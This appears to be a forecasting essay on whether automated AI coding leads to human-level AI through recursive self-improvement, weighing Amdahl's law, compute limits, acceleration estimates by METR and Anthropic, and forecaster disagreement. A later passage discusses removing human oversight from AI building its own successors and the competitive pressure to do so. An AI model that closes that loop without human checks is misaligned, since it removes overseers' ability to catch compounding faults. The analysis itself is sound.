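People who would raise their estimate of the chance of human-level AI when an automated coder arrives are assuming that programming leads on to other abilities. The argument for this goes back to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1959 that once people had built a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one. He expected an "explosion" to follow, with machines taking over all the problems of science and technology. In his better-known 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", he imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same.

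Good's dates were much too early, but his argument doesn't depend on them. The 1965 version is little help in forecasting human-level AI, because it starts from a machine already well past that level. The 1959 version assumes only a machine that is good at designing machines.

In the modern version, AI at first only writes the code for AI research. It then chooses and runs the experiments, and finally designs, trains and tests its own successor, which takes over the job. When this recursive self-improvement is complete, people do little more than check the results, and Anthropic expects the pace to depend almost entirely on computing power. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, reports that some economic models predict many years of progress would then fit into months, but it also found significant disagreement.

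The argument needs four premises:

- AI that can write the code for AI research can also learn to do the rest of the research, including deciding what to try.
- Faster research work makes AI itself improve faster, even though experiments also need computing power.
- Each improvement speeds up research by enough to make up for the next one being harder to find.
- The AI that comes out of this is good at other cognitive work too, and not only at AI research.

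If any of these is false, automated programming could still be enormously useful, but it wouldn't lead quickly to human-level AI.

### From writing code to doing research

AI already beats people at some research tasks that have a fixed goal and a score. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs don't speed up by anything close to 52 times.

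In a more ambitious experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

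The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, which goes far beyond writing code to order. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The agents also had more time, about 800 hours in total, compared with about 80 for two people working an ordinary week. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent is a better researcher than a person hour for hour, though that may not matter to a company that can buy research at $22 an hour.

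Anthropic also tested whether Claude can tell what to do next when an investigation is going wrong. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher was about to take a detour, such as chasing the wrong cause of a crash. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026.

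Anthropic chose moments when it already knew that the researcher could have done better, which favors the models. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's decision was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. That figure understates the quality of their suggestions, since a model that suggests the same good decision isn't counted as better. If the researcher could have done better on one decision in five, the 64% and 20% win rates would average out to about 29%. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either level, because the models faced the same 129 moments.

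None of these tests measures whether Claude can choose a problem worth months of work, and Anthropic agrees that Claude is still much weaker at this than the company's best people. But it argues that this kind of judgment matters less than people think, because big ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind all of today's leading models, come years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is a fair description of much AI research, and it supports the case for faster progress along the present path. Faster progress won't be enough, though, if that path stops short of human level.

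### Amdahl's law and the other 60%

Suppose coding takes up 40% of research time and AI makes it 20 times faster. The coding now takes 2% of the original time and the other 60% takes as long as before, so the whole job takes 62% of the original time. By Amdahl's law, the speedup is

1 / (0.60 + 0.40/20) = 1 / 0.62 ≈ 1.6

An AI that only writes code could speed up research by a factor of only about 1.7, even if it coded instantly. Anthropic has already run into a bottleneck outside code review. With Claude's help, its employees now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

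People who expect a rapid takeoff reply that AI is automating the other 60% as well. If AI made half of that 20 times faster too, the job would take 33.5% of the original time, a speedup of about 3. If only 5% of the work stayed at human speed, the speedup would be about 10. Most of the gain therefore comes when the last of the work is automated, so a slow start is weak evidence against a later takeoff. But if the last tenth proved hard to automate, it could hold up the whole job.

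There is some evidence that the other 60% has not stayed fixed. Kwa observes that if the rest of the job were a strict bottleneck, there would be a limit to how much faster coding could raise the amount of code. With the 40/60 split above, engineers who kept the two kinds of work in proportion could produce at most 1.7 times as much code. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much by mid-2026. Either a lot of that code had little value or their other work had also become much faster, and probably both.

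### Researchers, experiments and computing power

The best evidence that faster research makes AI improve faster is METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. METR's team spent 11 weeks on the estimate and interviewed about 15 employees, but the result is less certain than the headlines suggested. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

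If the doubling is real and AI caused it, researchers must have become much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) gives a rough estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If each normally supplies half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double.

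Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labor. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times as much, and raises it to about ten because researchers have been using up the easy discoveries faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. The agreement between these two figures is interesting but not very strong, because Cotra considers the figure of ten very uncertain and Anthropic's staff were reporting a speedup of four times in March.

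Cotra's calculation leaves out the extra computing power that Karthik Tadepalli thinks the researchers received for their experiments. To include it, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

With computing power fixed, doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labor. If computing power for research also doubles, it takes only twice as much labor. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for growth in computing power lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. METR saw internal data that Tadepalli did not, but Anthropic redacted its reasons for the 80%, so outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

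The dispute matters because AI can multiply labor much faster than anyone can build data centers. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that a team that sets up its tests in hours instead of days still needs machines, electricity and clean data to run them. How much this limits progress depends on how far labor can replace computing power. In Greenblatt's formula, ten times the labor with no extra computing power still gives 3.5 times the progress, perhaps because researchers choose their experiments more carefully. If neither can replace the other, the extra labor adds nothing. The real gain is probably in between, and it could shrink toward zero as AI labor becomes plentiful and only computing power is scarce.

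### Whether the speedup feeds on itself

A one-time doubling of the pace of progress would bring human-level AI closer but would not cause an intelligence explosion, which requires each round of improvement to make the next one come sooner.

Suppose the first round of research takes 12 months and produces an AI that doubles the speed of research, and each later round doubles it again. If each round takes one and a half times as much work as the one before, progress accelerates, with the second round taking 9 months and the third less than 7. If each round takes three times as much work, progress slows down despite the doublings, with the second round taking 18 months and the third 27.

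In Cotra's extrapolation, which she calls naive, the acceleration compounds until it produces superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over that period. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take METR's finding largely on trust.

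Anthropic has become more definite about its expectations. In the November 2 version of its prospectus, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that by November 10, when it filed another version, Anthropic had decided it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Under the policy, a doubling of progress counts even if the company only expects it, as long as AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

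The decision is a forecast, and Anthropic did not name the models it meant or say how much acceleration it expected from them. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgment uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already met the threshold by July 15. METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress was then 1.97 times as fast as normal, although most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward "not yet".

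Anthropic may also choose not to close the loop completely. According to Europa Press, the company does not expect Claude to be able to safely build successive generations of models without meaningful human oversight, even once that is technically possible. It worries, among other things, that a rare fault in one model could get worse as each model builds the next. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original prospectus as making a closed loop the core of the business plan, without which rivals would win. A company in that position will find it hard to keep people involved if they slow the work down.

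### From AI research to everything else

An AI could take over AI research and still fall short of human level, which requires the ability to do virtually every cognitive task. Training works best when a computer can score the answer, which is often possible in AI research, but there is no quick way to score a legal strategy, a school reform or a history of the Ottoman Empire. A company that trains its models ten times as fast will not get ten times as many reliable assessments of such work. In METR's latest tests, AI does much worse on the tasks that need judgment.

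Anthropic expects the skills needed for AI research to transfer to the rest of science. It also points out that language models were once bad at explaining jokes and working out what people believe, and then became good at both. Research judgment could improve in the same way. This is a reasonable guess, since models trained on all kinds of text have repeatedly picked up abilities they weren't specifically trained for. But it is the least tested part of the argument, because nearly all the evidence of acceleration comes from coding, benchmarks and AI research itself.

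Physical work is less of an obstacle to human-level AI if the term is defined by cognitive tasks. Anthropic gives the example of a drug whose effects appear only after decades of use, which no amount of intelligence can discover in a weekend. Such delays limit how quickly AI can cure diseases, but they don't prevent an AI from matching a pharmacologist, who has to wait for the same results. Physical work is more of a constraint on computing power, because people still have to make the chips and connect the data centers to the grid. It also matters more if human-level AI is defined to include physical jobs such as plumbing.

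A harder objection is that today's methods may produce an excellent AI engineer but not human-level AI. John McCarthy thought in 1972 that the field still needed a stroke of genius, and Anthropic accepts that the field might need a replacement for the Transformer. Automated research could find one sooner by trying more ideas, but if the AI doing the research has inherited its makers' assumptions about what is promising, it could spend its time perfecting the existing design instead. A better approach could also be hard to recognize, because it may look worse than the old one until somebody has spent a lot of money on it.

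### How long the gap might be

Forecasters disagree even more about how long human-level AI will take to follow automated programming than about when automated programming will arrive. In the *AI 2027* scenario, superintelligence arrives about a year after AI takes over all coding. Lifland and colleagues now expect a similarly short gap, and give roughly even odds that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive in the same year as a superhuman AI researcher. They also cite a simple model by Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in around a year if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration.

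In August, Brendan Halstead, a member of the same group, allowed for a longer gap between an automated coder and AI that matches top experts. Because the group's model left out AI's help with designing chips, he capped the gap at two years in a quarter of his simulations, five years in another quarter and ten years in another, with no cap in the rest. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations, in case some research steps have to happen one after another.

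The Forecasting Research Institute's panel implies a gap of about twenty years. Its median superforecaster gave 2028 for AI that can usually complete eight-hour software tasks and 2047 for AGI, and its median expert gave 2030 and 2050. Subtracting one median from another is crude, and the AGI dates assume that AGI arrives this century. An AI that usually finishes a day's programming is also less capable than an automated coder, so the gap after an automated coder should be somewhat shorter. But these adjustments would not reduce the gap from twenty years to one. The panel and those who expect a one-year gap seem to disagree about whether the feedback loop of AI improving AI works at all. A forecaster who gives the loop an even chance of working should expect either a very short gap or a long one, with less probability in the middle.

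Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He points out that such dates are uncertain because small changes in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change when it reaches a given point.

### Signs that the loop is closing or stalling

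The most direct measure is the share of Anthropic's model research that Claude leads, which rose from zero in February 2026 to 26% in August. If it kept rising by 26 points every six months, Claude would lead all of it by about January 2028. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the company's data and similarly found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. But progress may slow if the last tasks are the hardest, so several other measurements are worth watching too. The thresholds below are rough.

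| Measurement | Loop closing | Loop stalling |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research that Claude leads | More than half by mid-2027 and still rising | Levels off well short of 100% |
| Pace of progress compared with the years before AI helped | Rises from about 2x to 3x or more during 2027 | Stays near 2x or falls back |
| AI's choice of next step, on a random sample of decisions | Beats experienced researchers about half the time or more | Wins mainly where the researcher made a mistake |
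| Progress while computing power for experiments stays the same | Keeps accelerating | Slows until more computing power arrives |
| Results found by agents on small models | Usually work on the largest models too | Often fail to carry over |
| Tasks without checkable answers | Improve about as fast as coding | Fall further behind coding |

Only the last row tests whether the loop leads to human-level AI, and not just to better AI research. If the first five rows pointed toward closing in a given year and the last pointed toward stalling, that would be good news for AI companies, but forecasters would have little reason to move their dates for human-level AI much closer.

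Outsiders will probably learn the results late. Anthropic's public models lag behind its internal ones, and Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at the public ones could reasonably conclude that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump. Even Anthropic, which has its own data, acknowledged in the November 2 prospectus that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
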